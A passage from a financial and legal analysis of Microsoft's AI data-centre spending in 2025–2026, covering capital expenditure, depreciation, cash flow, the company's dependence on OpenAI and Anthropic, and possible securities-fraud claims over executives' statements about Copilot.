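Capital expenditure in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend, because Microsoft records the full value of a long data-centre lease in the quarter the lease begins. New leases added $11.1 billion in July to September 2025, a quarter in which Microsoft had expected to spend $30 billion in total, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). They added only $4.7 billion in January to March 2026. Capital expenditure fell 15% that quarter, just after the results that had alarmed investors, and Amy Hood attributed the drop to the timing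 of leases and the normal unevenness of construction.

The share of spending that goes to short-lived equipment has changed more steadily, rising from about half in July to September 2025 to two-thirds in each of the next three quarters and three-quarters in July to September 2026. Spending on this equipment almost doubled over the year, from about $17.5 billion to $33.9 billion, while total capital expenditure rose 30%. Part of that increase came from higher memory and storage prices and added no computing power.

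### Three forecasts for one calendar year

Microsoft put its capital expenditure for calendar 2026 at $190 billion in April, $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. That period covers the second half of FY26 and the first half of FY27. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Azure Grew 40%*, an article for the investment site 24/7 Wall St., mistakenly gives the $175 billion as the forecast for fiscal 2027. In July Hood said that spending would grow in FY27 but gave no total.

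Hood attributed about $25 billion of the original $190 billion to higher component prices. The cut to $175 billion came from a change in accounting. From July 2026 Microsoft assumes that its data centres and offices will last 25 years, not 15. American accounting rules generally treat a lease much like a purchase if it covers most of a building's life, and companies commonly set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease covered a building's whole life under the old assumption but covers only 60% of it under the new one. More of Microsoft's new leases will therefore count as ordinary rent, which the company leaves out of capital expenditure. Hood told analysts that the investment plan was otherwise unchanged, according to Microsoft's July transcript.

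The last $5 billion is mostly a matter of timing, because the late delivery of leased capacity held spending below forecast in July to September. Adding up the first nine months of 2026 gives:

$31.9 billion + $41 billion + $45.2 billion = $118.1 billion

That leaves about $52 billion for the last three months, in line with Hood's October forecast of more than $50 billion. She expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, when the delayed capacity should arrive. Nothing Hood said suggests that Microsoft became less confident about spending between April and October, though the three headline numbers alone might give that impression.

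The accounting change also distorts comparisons with calendar year 2025, when Microsoft spent about $118 billion. The October forecast is 44% higher than that, but under the old rules it would have been about $185 billion, or 57% higher.

### How a purchase reaches profit

Accountants call the charge that spreads a server's cost over its expected life depreciation. It starts only once the machine is in service.

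Where the depreciation appears in the accounts depends on who uses the machine. If it serves Azure or Copilot customers, the depreciation is part of the cost of revenue, which Microsoft subtracts from sales to get gross profit. If researchers use it, the depreciation is part of operating expenses, which Microsoft subtracts from gross profit. Chips kept for research therefore reduce the operating margin, which counts both kinds of cost, but not the gross margin (gross profit as a percentage of sales).

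The September 2026 quarter shows the scale. Three-quarters of $45.2 billion is about $33.9 billion of short-lived equipment. Assuming that all of it lasts six years:

$33.9 billion ÷ 6 = $5.65 billion a year

The same equipment costs more each year if it has a shorter life.

| Assumed life | Yearly depreciation on $33.9 billion |
|---|---|
| 6 years | $5.65 billion |
| 5 years | $6.8 billion |
| 4 years | $8.5 billion |
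| 3 years | $11.3 billion |

Microsoft pays $33.9 billion in every row. A shorter useful life only brings the expense forward, unless the equipment stops producing revenue before that life ends. If Microsoft assumed six years and retired the equipment after four, it would have to write off the remaining third of the price, $11.3 billion, at once.

One quarter's purchases are small compared with Microsoft's operating profit of more than $155 billion in FY26, but they accumulate. If Microsoft bought $33.9 billion of equipment every quarter, its yearly depreciation would rise by $5.65 billion each quarter for six years, until it reached $135.6 billion and matched the yearly spending. Current profits reflect only a fraction of what the company is now committing, so they make the investment look better than it is, even if it turns out well.

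### Margins and cash

Microsoft Cloud, which combines Azure, commercial Microsoft 365 and the company's other business cloud services, had a gross margin of 66% in January to March 2026, 65% in April to June and 66% in July to September. Each was lower than a year earlier. *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call by the research company AlphaSense, gives Hood's forecast for October to December as about 65%.

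Microsoft's overall margin can fall without Azure becoming less profitable. Azure earns less per dollar of sales than Office software does, and Microsoft blames much of the decline on Azure growing faster than the rest of the company. If a company has equal sales of software at an 80% margin and cloud computing at a 50% margin, its average margin is 65%. If the cloud margin then improves to 52% while cloud grows to two-thirds of sales, the average falls to about 61%, even though neither business has become less profitable. Hood says something similar happened in the September quarter, when Azure's own margins improved. Microsoft does not publish Azure's margins, so investors have to take her word for the improvement.

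Operating margin has held up better. It was 46% in the March quarter, 45% in June and 50% in September, each slightly higher than a year before. In the September quarter gross profit grew 17%, more slowly than revenue, but operating expenses grew only 6%. Microsoft had also cut its headcount by 2% in the year to June. Savings on staff and other overheads helped considerably to keep the operating margin steady, so it is weaker evidence of the return on data centres than investors might hope.

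Hood's next forecast shows more strain. For October to December, she expects the cost of revenue to rise 26% to 27% while sales grow 18% to 19%, with operating margin slightly lower than a year earlier. She said in July that the margin should fall by less than a percentage point for the whole of FY27. These margins exclude interest on leased data centres, which Microsoft deducts after calculating operating profit.

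Free cash flow shows the spending sooner than profit does, because depreciation doesn't affect it.

| Quarter | Cash from operations | Paid for property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | About $45.0 billion | About $19.4 billion | About $25.6 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $35.8 billion | $29.9 billion | $5.9 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $46.7 billion | $30.9 billion | $15.8 billion |
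| April–June 2026 | $55.4 billion | $35.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | $18.6 billion |

(The first row is an estimate. It uses the 29% growth in operating cash that AlphaSense gives for the latest quarter, and Ehsan's figure of $115.95 billion for FY26. Ehsan calls that capital expenditure, but it appears to be cash payments alone, which is why it is about $29 billion below the total that includes leases.)

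Free cash flow has recovered from the low of $5.9 billion that investors saw in January. Over the year to September 2026, however, it fell by more than 25%, because payments for property and equipment doubled while cash from operations rose 29%. Ben Reitzes's worry about cash was therefore reasonable, but Microsoft is not short of it. Free cash flow over the last four quarters came to about $60 billion, or $15 billion a quarter, compared with the $10.2 billion a quarter that the company has lately been returning to shareholders. Hood expects free cash flow to stay positive throughout FY27. Herrera reported that Meta's had turned negative by October.

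Moving leases out of capital expenditure may make Microsoft's capital expenditure look lower even though the buildings it leases are the same, but it won't improve free cash flow and may make it look slightly worse. Ordinary rent reduces cash from operations, and therefore free cash flow, whereas most of the repayment on a lease treated as a purchase counts as financing and doesn't affect free cash flow.

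### The reported 20% cost cuts

In mid-October 2026 a news report, citing people familiar with the plans, said an Azure executive had asked team leaders to cut costs by at least 20%. Ehsan's account identifies the executive as Girish Bablani, whose group of about 11,500 people builds software for Microsoft's cloud servers. The savings would help pay for AI data centres and for higher salaries to stop engineers leaving for rivals such as Anthropic. Ending contracts with outside suppliers was one possible step. The report did not say whether Microsoft would cut jobs.

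Microsoft denied the story the same day. "Azure leadership has not directed teams to develop cost-cutting plans," a spokesperson said, adding that every responsible company prepares for a range of scenarios. The remark about scenarios leaves open the possibility that managers discussed what a 20% cut would involve, which may be how the story began. The cuts remain unconfirmed.

Even the original report concerned only one group, not all of Azure. The group's budget is not public, but if each of its people cost Microsoft $400,000 a year, the total would be $4.6 billion and a 20% cut would save about $0.9 billion. That is 2% of what Microsoft spent on capital equipment and leases in the September quarter. Such savings could help hold the operating margin steady or keep some engineers from leaving, but they could not pay for much of a data centre programme. Ehsan suggests that a business growing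 this fast would seldom look for such cuts unless its growth cost more than it appears to, though this argument would be stronger if Microsoft had ordered the cuts.

### Why Microsoft thinks the spending is safe

Microsoft mainly argues that it buys equipment for customers who have already signed contracts. According to Millward, Hood told analysts in October 2025 that the company matched its purchases of short-lived equipment to the length of customers' contracts, which limits the risk of buying too much. She made the same point in January with her remark about GPUs contracted for most of their useful lives. At the end of September 2026, Microsoft had a contracted backlog of $677 billion, of which it expected to earn about 30%, or $200 billion, within a year.

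The backlog is large but only a rough measure of demand for chips. It covers all of Microsoft's commercial contracts, including Microsoft 365 subscriptions that need few GPUs. It also did not grow between June and September, while the company spent another $45.2 billion. Signed contracts protect Microsoft only if the customers can pay, and OpenAI's ability to do so is a particular concern.

The contracts may also end before the chips reach the end of their useful lives. In July Hood put the average duration of the backlog at 2.3 years, well under the six years assumed for the equipment. If she meant the average wait before Microsoft earns the money, a typical contract with equal payments over time could have between four and five years left. GPU contracts may be longer than the rest, as Hood implied in January, but Microsoft will probably still have to find new business for many of the chips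 later in their lives.

Mark Moerdler of Bernstein has repeatedly pressed Hood on this subject. In April he told her that investors were nervous because capital expenditure was growing so much faster than revenue. According to Microsoft's transcript, she replied that only spending on short-lived equipment closely tracks sales, that about a third of the money goes into assets meant to last 15 years or more, and that new capacity takes time to start earning. Her explanation of the delay is fair, and the earlier spending was already producing revenue. Microsoft's AI business was by then bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $37 billion, up 123%.

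In July Moerdler asked what would happen if the industry had built too much. Hood said Microsoft could slow its purchases of chips, which arrive fairly quickly after ordering, and delay fitting out new buildings. Hood added that it could also use spare machines for its own products. Satya Nadella mentioned that everyone was reading a book about 1873, the year an American railway boom ended in a financial panic, and said Microsoft had to run "an efficient railroad".

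Hood's answer is persuasive for chips that Microsoft has not yet bought, but much less so for those already in its data centres, because the company cannot recover their cost by ordering fewer next year. Using those chips for Copilot instead would help only if Copilot's customers paid enough.

### Why the chips might not earn their cost

A chip can lose most of its value without breaking, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Microsoft's announcements show how fast this happens. Nadella said in July that Maia 200, a chip Microsoft designed, did 30% more work per dollar than the newest other hardware in its data centres. To match that, anyone renting out the other hardware would have to charge about 23% less. By October the company had received its first Vera Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's next generation.

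An older GPU is worth running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of its electricity and upkeep. Microsoft's risk is that the rent might cover those costs but leave too little to pay for the chip.

There are good reasons to expect older machines to hold their value better than this suggests. Microsoft's engineers have repeatedly got more work out of existing equipment. Higher memory prices make new machines more expensive, which makes old ones more valuable. And while demand exceeds supply, customers will accept older machines. But they may become choosier once the shortage ends, and if component prices fall, Microsoft will have to earn back what it spent at 2026 prices while competing with companies that bought later and paid less.

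Azure's recent sales give a rough idea of how much depends on the life of the chips. Revenue in July to September 2026 was $10.8 billion higher than a year before, equivalent to about $43 billion over a full year. In the twelve months to September Microsoft spent about $155.6 billion, some $107.5 billion of it on short-lived equipment and $48.1 billion on longer-lived assets. Spreading the second sum over 15 years gives $3.2 billion a year. For the short-lived equipment:

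$107.5 billion ÷ 6 = $17.9 billion a year

$107.5 billion ÷ 3 = $35.8 billion a year

With a six-year life, the extra Azure revenue is about twice the $21 billion of new yearly depreciation. A three-year life raises the depreciation to $39 billion, leaving almost none of that revenue for electricity, staff or profit.

This comparison is crude. Its figure for Azure's costs includes chips that serve Copilot and researchers, replacements for worn-out servers, and machines that Microsoft had not yet switched on, so the return looks worse than it is. But the comparison also treats growth that engineers got from older machines as a return on the new equipment, and it omits leases that Microsoft no longer counts. Even so, the spending looks affordable if the chips earn money for six years and bad if they earn it for only three, and the available evidence does not establish how long they will keep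 earning.

### What would settle the argument

The most useful figure would be the rent customers pay for the same GPU in its first, third and fifth years. A slow decline would support Microsoft's position. If rents collapsed once the first contracts ended, the company would have bought equipment that could not pay for itself, however strong demand was at the time of the order. Microsoft could help by publishing the share of older GPUs still in paid use, and the average length of its GPU contracts separately from the rest of the backlog.

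Azure's gross margin would be the next best measure, especially over a period when the company was adding less equipment. Microsoft now reports Azure's revenue in dollars, but not its margin. Without that figure, investors can watch for large write-offs or a shorter assumed life for servers. The July change applied to buildings, so it gives no information about chips.

Free cash flow will be a better test of the spending once data centre construction slows. If it rises strongly while Azure keeps its customers, the existing equipment is earning enough to justify its cost. A rise that comes only from buying fewer chips, with sales stalling soon afterwards, would be much less reassuring. The GPUs that Microsoft put into service in late 2025 will be only three years old in late 2028, and many may still be under their first contracts then.

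## How far the demand depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI provides about a tenth of Microsoft's current revenue but more than a third of the revenue customers have promised it. Anthropic has promised far less. The risk of Microsoft's chip purchases depends partly on whether the two companies can pay.

### The two agreements

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership in October 2025. According to Parameter, Microsoft ended up with a 27% stake valued at $135 billion, which puts OpenAI's total value at $500 billion, and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new computing business before any other cloud company.

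Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in April 2026. The Polish technology site CentrumXP reports that the revision allowed OpenAI to use Amazon's cloud as well. The $250 billion commitment to Azure remained, but Microsoft now has less influence over OpenAI's future cloud purchases. This does Microsoft little harm while it has more demand than chips. It could do more harm once the shortage ends, because OpenAI will be able to make cloud companies compete for its business.

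Microsoft's November 2025 agreement with Anthropic is much smaller than its agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity.

### What the backlog contains

If a customer signs a five-year, $100 million contract for Azure services, Microsoft counts the $100 million as new bookings only in the quarter when the contract is signed, and adds it to the contracted backlog, which carries over from one quarter to the next. If the customer uses $5 million of services in the next quarter, that $5 million becomes revenue and the contract's share of the backlog falls to $95 million.

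Microsoft's backlog grew mostly in a single jump.

| End of | Contracted backlog | Growth over a year | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $392 billion | 51% | About 8% (estimate) |
| December 2025 | $625 billion | 110% | About 45% |
| March 2026 | $627 billion | 99% | Probably higher than in June |
| June 2026 | $678 billion | 84% | Between a third and two-fifths (estimate) |
| September 2026 | $677 billion | 73% | Unknown |

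The estimate for September 2025 is the roughly $281 billion OpenAI owed at the end of December minus the $250 billion it had promised in October. That leaves about $31 billion, or 8% of the September backlog. The true figure was probably a little higher, because OpenAI would have used up some of its older contracts during the autumn.

OpenAI's share of the backlog rose from roughly a twelfth to nearly half in three months. When an analyst asked about concentration on the call of 29 October 2025, Amy Hood replied that the backlog covered "numerous products" and "customers of all sizes", as Millward reported. That was a fair description of the $392 billion backlog, but already a poor guide to the next total, which would include OpenAI's $250 billion commitment.

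For June 2026, Microsoft gave two growth rates on its July call: 84% for the whole backlog and 25% without OpenAI. These set a minimum for OpenAI's share. The backlog a year earlier was $678 billion ÷ 1.84, or about $368 billion. If OpenAI had owed none of that, the rest of the backlog would have grown to:

$368 billion × 1.25 = $460 billion

That leaves $218 billion for OpenAI, or 32%. If OpenAI already owed anything in June 2025, its share in 2026 would be larger. A second estimate starts from December's $281 billion and subtracts all $24 billion of revenue that Microsoft recorded from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, which gives $257 billion, or 38%. The second estimate may be higher because OpenAI owed more in June 2025 than the $218 billion minimum assumes, or because the April revision reduced some older commitments.

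Anthropic's share is small by any estimate. If the December total included its full $30 billion, Anthropic owed just under 5% of that total, and OpenAI and Anthropic together owed half.

Hood said in July that all of the backlog's increase during the June quarter, about $51 billion, came from customers outside the "frontier model companies", Microsoft's term for developers of the most advanced AI models. This is better news for Microsoft than the 84%, because it shows that ordinary customers signed more and that the increase didn't depend on one enormous contract.

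### Why bookings fell

New commercial bookings fell 12% in July to September 2026, even though Azure grew 48%. AlphaSense's summary of the October call attributes the fall mainly to large Azure commitments in the same quarter of 2025. Another large Azure commitment, from a customer the summary does not name, made up some of the difference.

The earlier quarter was certainly unusual. Directions on Microsoft reported at the time that bookings had risen 112%, in substantial part because of OpenAI, and that this did not yet include the $250 billion. If bookings in July to September 2024 were 100, they were 212 a year later. The latest figure is then:

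212 × 0.88 ≈ 187

Bookings were thus still 87% above their level of two years before. The fall says little about current demand.

A much steeper fall is likely in the results due in January 2027, because the comparison will be with the quarter that included OpenAI's $250 billion. The backlog's annual growth rate will drop too, to 8% if the backlog stays at $677 billion, compared with the 73% that Microsoft reported in October. Hood warned in July that the OpenAI contracts would make both growth rates volatile. Reading 8% as a collapse in demand would be as mistaken as reading the 73% as a boom.

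### How much of today's revenue comes from OpenAI

Microsoft first disclosed its revenue from OpenAI in its annual report for fiscal 2026. CentrumXP gives the figure as $24.1 billion, which includes Azure services and the share of its own revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft.

| Microsoft revenue in fiscal 2026 | Total | OpenAI's $24.1 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $331 billion | 7% |
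| Microsoft Cloud | $214 billion | 11% |
| Azure | $102 billion | Up to 24% |
| AI products and services | About $34 billion (implied) | About 70% |

The Azure figure is a maximum because some of the revenue-sharing payments may count outside Azure. The last row uses an estimate from Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, in Windows Central. The estimate implies AI revenue of about $34 billion, which is at least consistent with the annual rate of $37 billion that Microsoft gave in April.

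On the July call, Hood used a comparison more favourable to Microsoft, saying that nearly 90% of Microsoft Cloud's annual revenue came from customers outside the frontier model companies. This is consistent with the table, but Microsoft Cloud includes Office subscriptions, which have little to do with whether anyone besides OpenAI wants the new AI data centres. The 70% figure is more relevant to that question, but it overstates the dependence if applied to Azure as a whole, where at least three-quarters of revenue came from other customers.

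OpenAI accounts for a growing share of Microsoft's revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion from July to September 2026, about 11% of the company's revenue. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. As recently as March, no single customer had accounted for more than 10% of revenue, according to a Microsoft quarterly filing.

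OpenAI's spending may also explain part of Azure's acceleration. OpenAI was worth about $6 billion to Microsoft in an average quarter of fiscal 2026, and $4 billion more than that in the latest one. Azure brought in about $25.5 billion in an average quarter and $33.2 billion in the latest, an increase of $7.7 billion. If all of OpenAI's extra spending went through Azure, it accounted for about half of that increase. The calculation is rough, since part of the $4 billion may be revenue-sharing, but it makes the climb to 48% look less broad than Hood's account of efficiency gains and better models suggested. The efficiency gains explain where Microsoft found the capacity, but not which customers used it.

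Microsoft also depends on the two developers as suppliers, which the revenue figures don't show. If a bank pays Microsoft to run an OpenAI model on Azure, its payment counts toward the 90% from other customers. Satya Nadella argues that models are interchangeable, and he said in July that the number of customers building with models from several developers had risen fivefold since January. Being able to switch models protects Microsoft if one of the two developers falls behind or raises its prices, though many of the alternatives still come from the other developer.

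### The circularity objection

Critics of these deals argue that an AI developer's spending isn't proper evidence of demand if the money came from the company that reports it as revenue. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* makes this objection, noting that Microsoft partly owns its largest AI customer and has promised to fund it.

A small example shows why this would matter. A cloud company invests $10 million in a start-up that has no other money. The start-up spends all of it on the cloud company's services, which cost $6 million to provide. The cloud company reports revenue of $10 million and a gross profit of $4 million, and it owns shares that it paid $10 million for. Its cash tells a different story:

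−$10 million + $10 million − $6 million = −$6 million

If the start-up then fails, the shares become worthless and the cloud company writes off $10 million, which turns the earlier $4 million profit into a $6 million loss. This can happen without anyone breaking an accounting rule, but the revenue was never evidence that anyone else wanted what the start-up made.

Now suppose the start-up also gets $90 million from its own customers and other investors, and spends the full $100 million on the same services, which cost the cloud company the same share of revenue to provide. The cloud company ends with $30 million more cash than it started with, and only a tenth of its revenue from the start-up is money it had invested.

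OpenAI is much closer to the second case. Microsoft has committed $13 billion to it over the life of the partnership, about 5% of the $250 billion that OpenAI promised to spend. By June 2026 Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion, less than half of the revenue it recorded from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 alone. It had already paid $11.7 billion by December, according to Game Industry Library's summary of that month's filing, so it added only about $0.2 billion in the next six months. Anthropic's deal is proportionally more circular, since Microsoft's $5 billion would cover a sixth of the $30 billion, but the sums are smaller.

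The objection is therefore weak as an account of where Microsoft's revenue comes from. Nearly all of OpenAI's current spending has to come from its customers, lenders or other investors. Microsoft's accounts can't show how much each provides. The split matters because subscriptions from people who use ChatGPT are evidence of lasting demand, while an investor's money is evidence only that the investor expects such demand later. If the investor is a chipmaker or cloud company hoping to sell to OpenAI, the funding is still circular, as in the example, but involves more companies.

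### How the OpenAI stake moves Microsoft's profit

Microsoft owns enough of OpenAI to influence it but not enough to control it. Under American accounting rules, an investor in that position usually records its share of the other company's profit or loss in its own results. So when OpenAI loses money, Microsoft's reported profit falls, even though no cash has left Microsoft.

Microsoft can also record a gain on its OpenAI stake without selling any of it. Suppose an investor owns 30% of a company with net assets of $100 million and values that stake at $30 million in its accounts. New investors then pay the company $100 million for shares, and the first investor's stake falls to 25%. That stake is now 25% of $200 million, or $50 million, and the investor records the $20 million increase as a dilution gain. Microsoft reported a dilution gain when OpenAI reorganized its ownership in October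 2025.

The effect on net income has been large and erratic, as the results releases from Microsoft show.

| Quarter | Reported net income | Effect of OpenAI | Net income without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $27.7 billion | −$3.1 billion | $30.8 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $38.5 billion | +$7.6 billion | $30.9 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $31.8 billion | Almost none | $31.8 billion |
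| April–June 2026 | $35.8 billion | +$0.5 billion | $35.3 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $36.6 billion | +$0.2 billion | $36.4 billion |

Reported profit jumped by nearly $11 billion between the first two quarters, while profit without OpenAI barely changed. In the December 2025 quarter, reported profit was up 60% on the year before, compared with 23% without OpenAI. Reported growth was also higher in the latest quarter, at 32% compared with 18% without OpenAI, this time because the $3.1 billion reduction had lowered the year-earlier figure.

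Microsoft publishes the second measure so that investors can follow its own business through these swings, and it is clearly better for that purpose. But it isn't neutral, because it includes the revenue Microsoft earns from OpenAI while leaving out Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses, which come partly from those same payments to Microsoft. Leaving out those losses made Microsoft's profit look 11% higher in July to September 2025.

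The adjustment also covers only OpenAI. Microsoft's adjusted profit for April to June 2026 still included a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic shares. Hood told investors that this gain and several smaller items had together added 27 cents to earnings per share. Without those 27 cents, adjusted earnings per share fall from $4.74 to $4.47, and their growth rate falls from 23% to about 16%.

### Whether the two can pay

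Anthropic looks able to meet its commitment. In November 2026 it went public in an offering of about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Even if half of that went to earlier shareholders, Anthropic's half would exceed the entire $30 billion it promised to Azure. Anthropic has other bills, but it can now also raise money by selling more shares. The share price has been volatile, falling below the offer price within a week and then standing about 45% above it on 4 December.

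OpenAI is harder to judge, and much more of the demand depends on it. It is buying rapidly, as the $10 billion quarter shows, but at that pace it would take more than six years to spend the $250 billion it has committed, and longer if one leaves out the revenue-sharing payments.

OpenAI's own sales therefore matter. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), published in early December, reports a warning sign, though a milder one than the headline may suggest, since a steady growth rate still means rising revenue. But OpenAI's payments to Microsoft have been accelerating. If its revenue does not accelerate too, OpenAI will have to cover the difference by cutting other costs or raising money from investors.

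There is no public sign that OpenAI has missed a payment. At the end of June it owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, equal to three months of purchases at the year's average rate, or less than three months at the faster rate it had probably reached by then. That is consistent with ordinary credit terms. It would be more worrying if the debt grew faster than OpenAI's purchases, and Microsoft's next annual report should make it possible to compare the two.

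If OpenAI cut back, Microsoft would still have the machines. Hood described the infrastructure in July as "pretty fungible", meaning that Microsoft can use it for other customers and models. Azure cannot meet current demand, so Microsoft could probably fill much of the space today. A gradual retreat by OpenAI might suit Nadella, who says he wants the business to be less concentrated.

The protection would be weakest if customers and investors lost interest in AI generally. OpenAI would then be most likely to default, and other buyers would want fewer chips too. Microsoft would lose orders and rental income at the same time as its OpenAI and Anthropic shares lost value.

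## Whether the statements could amount to securities fraud

Some of what Microsoft's executives said about Copilot in 2025 may have been misleading in the legal sense. To prove fraud, the shareholders must also show that the executives knew this or were reckless about it, which will be much harder.

Their claim rests on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under it. Investors who sue under these provisions must prove that the defendant made a false or misleading statement, that the statement was material (important enough to matter to a reasonable investor), that the defendant acted with scienter (intent to deceive or a high degree of recklessness), that investors relied on the statement, and that the deception caused their loss. The shareholders also rely on section 20(a), which would make the four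 executives liable for Microsoft's violations if they controlled the company, but this second claim fails if the first one does.

Many such cases end long before trial. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires shareholders to identify each misleading statement in their complaint, explain why it was misleading, and give specific facts that point to scienter. They normally cannot demand internal documents until a judge allows the case to proceed. This is a serious obstacle here because only Microsoft's records could show how well Copilot was doing in 2025.

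### Half-truths and silence

Companies have no general duty to tell investors everything of interest. The Supreme Court confirmed this in April 2024 in a case about Macquarie Infrastructure. A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil, and an international shipping rule was about to reduce demand for the dirtiest kind. An investor, Moab Partners, sued because Macquarie had not discussed the rule in its filings, which Moab alleged Item 303 required.

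According to Justia's summary of *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Court held that leaving out information required by Item 303 cannot support a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b) unless the omission makes a statement misleading. The justices compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake, which is a pure omission, with one who tells them he had dessert, which is a half-truth. Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

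The pension fund's Item 303 claim therefore cannot stand on its own. According to the official summary of the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab*, investors can still sue over half-truths created by a breach of Item 303, and the SEC can still enforce the rule itself. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the decision matched earlier rulings of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind judges in Seattle. The decision thus took little away from the fund's case.

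Microsoft's failure to publish the number of Copilot seats was a pure omission, so the shareholders have to connect it to something an executive said. The obvious candidate is Satya Nadella's October claim that more than 90% of the Fortune 500 used Microsoft 365 Copilot. It is a weak one, because the figure was apparently true and a careful listener could tell that it counted companies, not employees. In *Brody v. Transitional Hospitals* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held that an incomplete statement is misleading only if it creates an impression that differs materially from the facts.

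Jared Spataro's September remark is more promising for the shareholders. He said that 70% of the Fortune 500 were using Copilot "in a pretty extensive way", which is a claim about how much they used it. If most of those companies had bought seats for only a few hundred employees, the remark gave investors the wrong impression. When asked whether usage had met his expectations, Spataro also talked about the product's growth. If usage was below Microsoft's internal targets, a judge could reasonably treat that answer as a half-truth.

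The statements about data centres are a weaker basis for a fraud claim. Nadella accurately told shareholders in December that Microsoft's infrastructure was "at scale and building out rapidly". He didn't say which customers or products would get the new machines, so his silence about Copilot's priority is closer to a pure omission.

### "Best-in-class" and other praise

The phrase "best-in-class" appears in three of the challenged statements. In April 2025 Nadella said Microsoft was winning customers with "best-in-class AI capabilities", and in December Amy Hood used similar words about Windows. Courts call such language puffery, which is praise so vague that nobody could prove it wrong and no sensible investor would rely on it. The Ninth Circuit rejected a claim of this kind in *In re Cutera* (2010), and claims based on these two statements will probably fail for the same reason.

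Nadella's October statement was more specific. He said that outside benchmarks had ranked Copilot's new agent mode best-in-class, which can be proved true or false. But the fund doesn't allege that he invented the rankings, so its claim over this statement will probably fail too.

In December, Rajesh Jha claimed that customers had compared Copilot with rival tools and found a large, growing gap in Copilot's favor. This claim can also be checked. The shareholders could challenge it with evidence that customers made no such comparisons or got different results. So far they have offered surveys in which people preferred Gemini or ChatGPT, which measure popularity rather than what those customers found.

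### Forecasts

The 1995 act's safe harbour protects a company's forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without adequate warnings, the company is protected unless the shareholders prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. For other statements, proof that the speaker was reckless is enough.

Nadella's promise in October to increase AI capacity by over 80% within the year was a forecast, as was Jha's prediction that people would use Copilot to direct their other AI agents. The City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System argues in its complaint that Microsoft gave no meaningful warnings and that, in any case, the speakers knew their forecasts were false. It is hard to believe that Nadella knew the capacity forecast was false, because Microsoft added nearly a gigawatt in the same quarter, and the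 fund's real objection is to how Microsoft allocated that capacity.

The safe harbour does not protect claims about the past or present. Microsoft's executives presented record seat sales, the share of the Fortune 500 using Copilot and the growth in daily use as existing facts, so the company will need other defences for most of what they said about the assistant.

### Warnings about things that had already happened

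The fund also objects to Microsoft's warning that inadequate AI development *could* lead to products that do not work as intended. Its best precedent is the Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023).

Facebook had warned investors that outsiders might gain improper access to users' data. Its shareholders alleged that the company already knew Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused such data. The appeals court ruled that the shareholders had adequately alleged a false statement in Facebook's 2016 annual report, according to Justia's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023). The D&O Diary (2023) explains that the court followed its 2021 decision about Alphabet, Google's parent company. Under that decision, a warning that something "could" happen may mislead investors if it has already happened.

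Facebook took the case to the Supreme Court. The Justice Department supported the shareholders on this issue, arguing that a warning about a risk can falsely imply that the risk has not yet materialized. In November 2024 the Court dismissed the appeal without deciding it, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling still binds the judge in the Microsoft case.

The precedent is only loosely comparable. Facebook allegedly knew of a specific incident of the kind it was warning about. Microsoft's warning was mostly about AI incidents that might harm people or make them distrust the technology, and the fund doesn't describe such an incident. The words about products not working as intended are a closer match, since the failure that Nadella reported to Jha would be an example. But all large software products have faults, and an investor would hardly have read the warning as a promise that Copilot had none. The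 shareholders would have a stronger case with evidence that the faults were already costing Microsoft significant sales when it filed the reports.

### Whether investors would have cared

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would have significantly changed the total mix of information available to a reasonable investor. In one passage, the fund's lawyers use a test that is easier to meet, asking whether such an investor "might have considered" the facts important. The Supreme Court chose the stricter first test in 1976 and applied it to Rule 10b-5 in 1988.

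Copilot was a small part of Microsoft's business. At the list price of $30 a month, the seats it had sold by the end of 2025 would have brought in:

15 million × $30 × 12 = $5.4 billion a year

Microsoft's revenue in the December quarter was $81.3 billion, or about $325 billion at an annual rate, so Copilot would have accounted for roughly 1.7% of it, and less after discounts. Microsoft could argue that a number this small was immaterial, but that would be hard to square with its executives promoting Copilot at every event the fund cites. The number was probably material, because investors were also paying for future growth and analysts had been trying to guess the seat total for years.

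Whether the diversion of chips was material is a closer question. By Hood's minimum estimate, it reduced the company's revenue in the December quarter by less than half a percent. But investors watch Azure's growth rate closely, and a percentage point or two can matter more to them than the dollars involved. The benchmark scores of Microsoft's own model are the least likely of the alleged secrets to count as material, since Copilot ran largely on other developers' models.

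### The defence that investors already knew

Microsoft will probably argue that its capacity limits and rising costs were public well before January 2026. Lawyers call this a truth-on-the-market defence. The company's own results calls provide much of the evidence for it.

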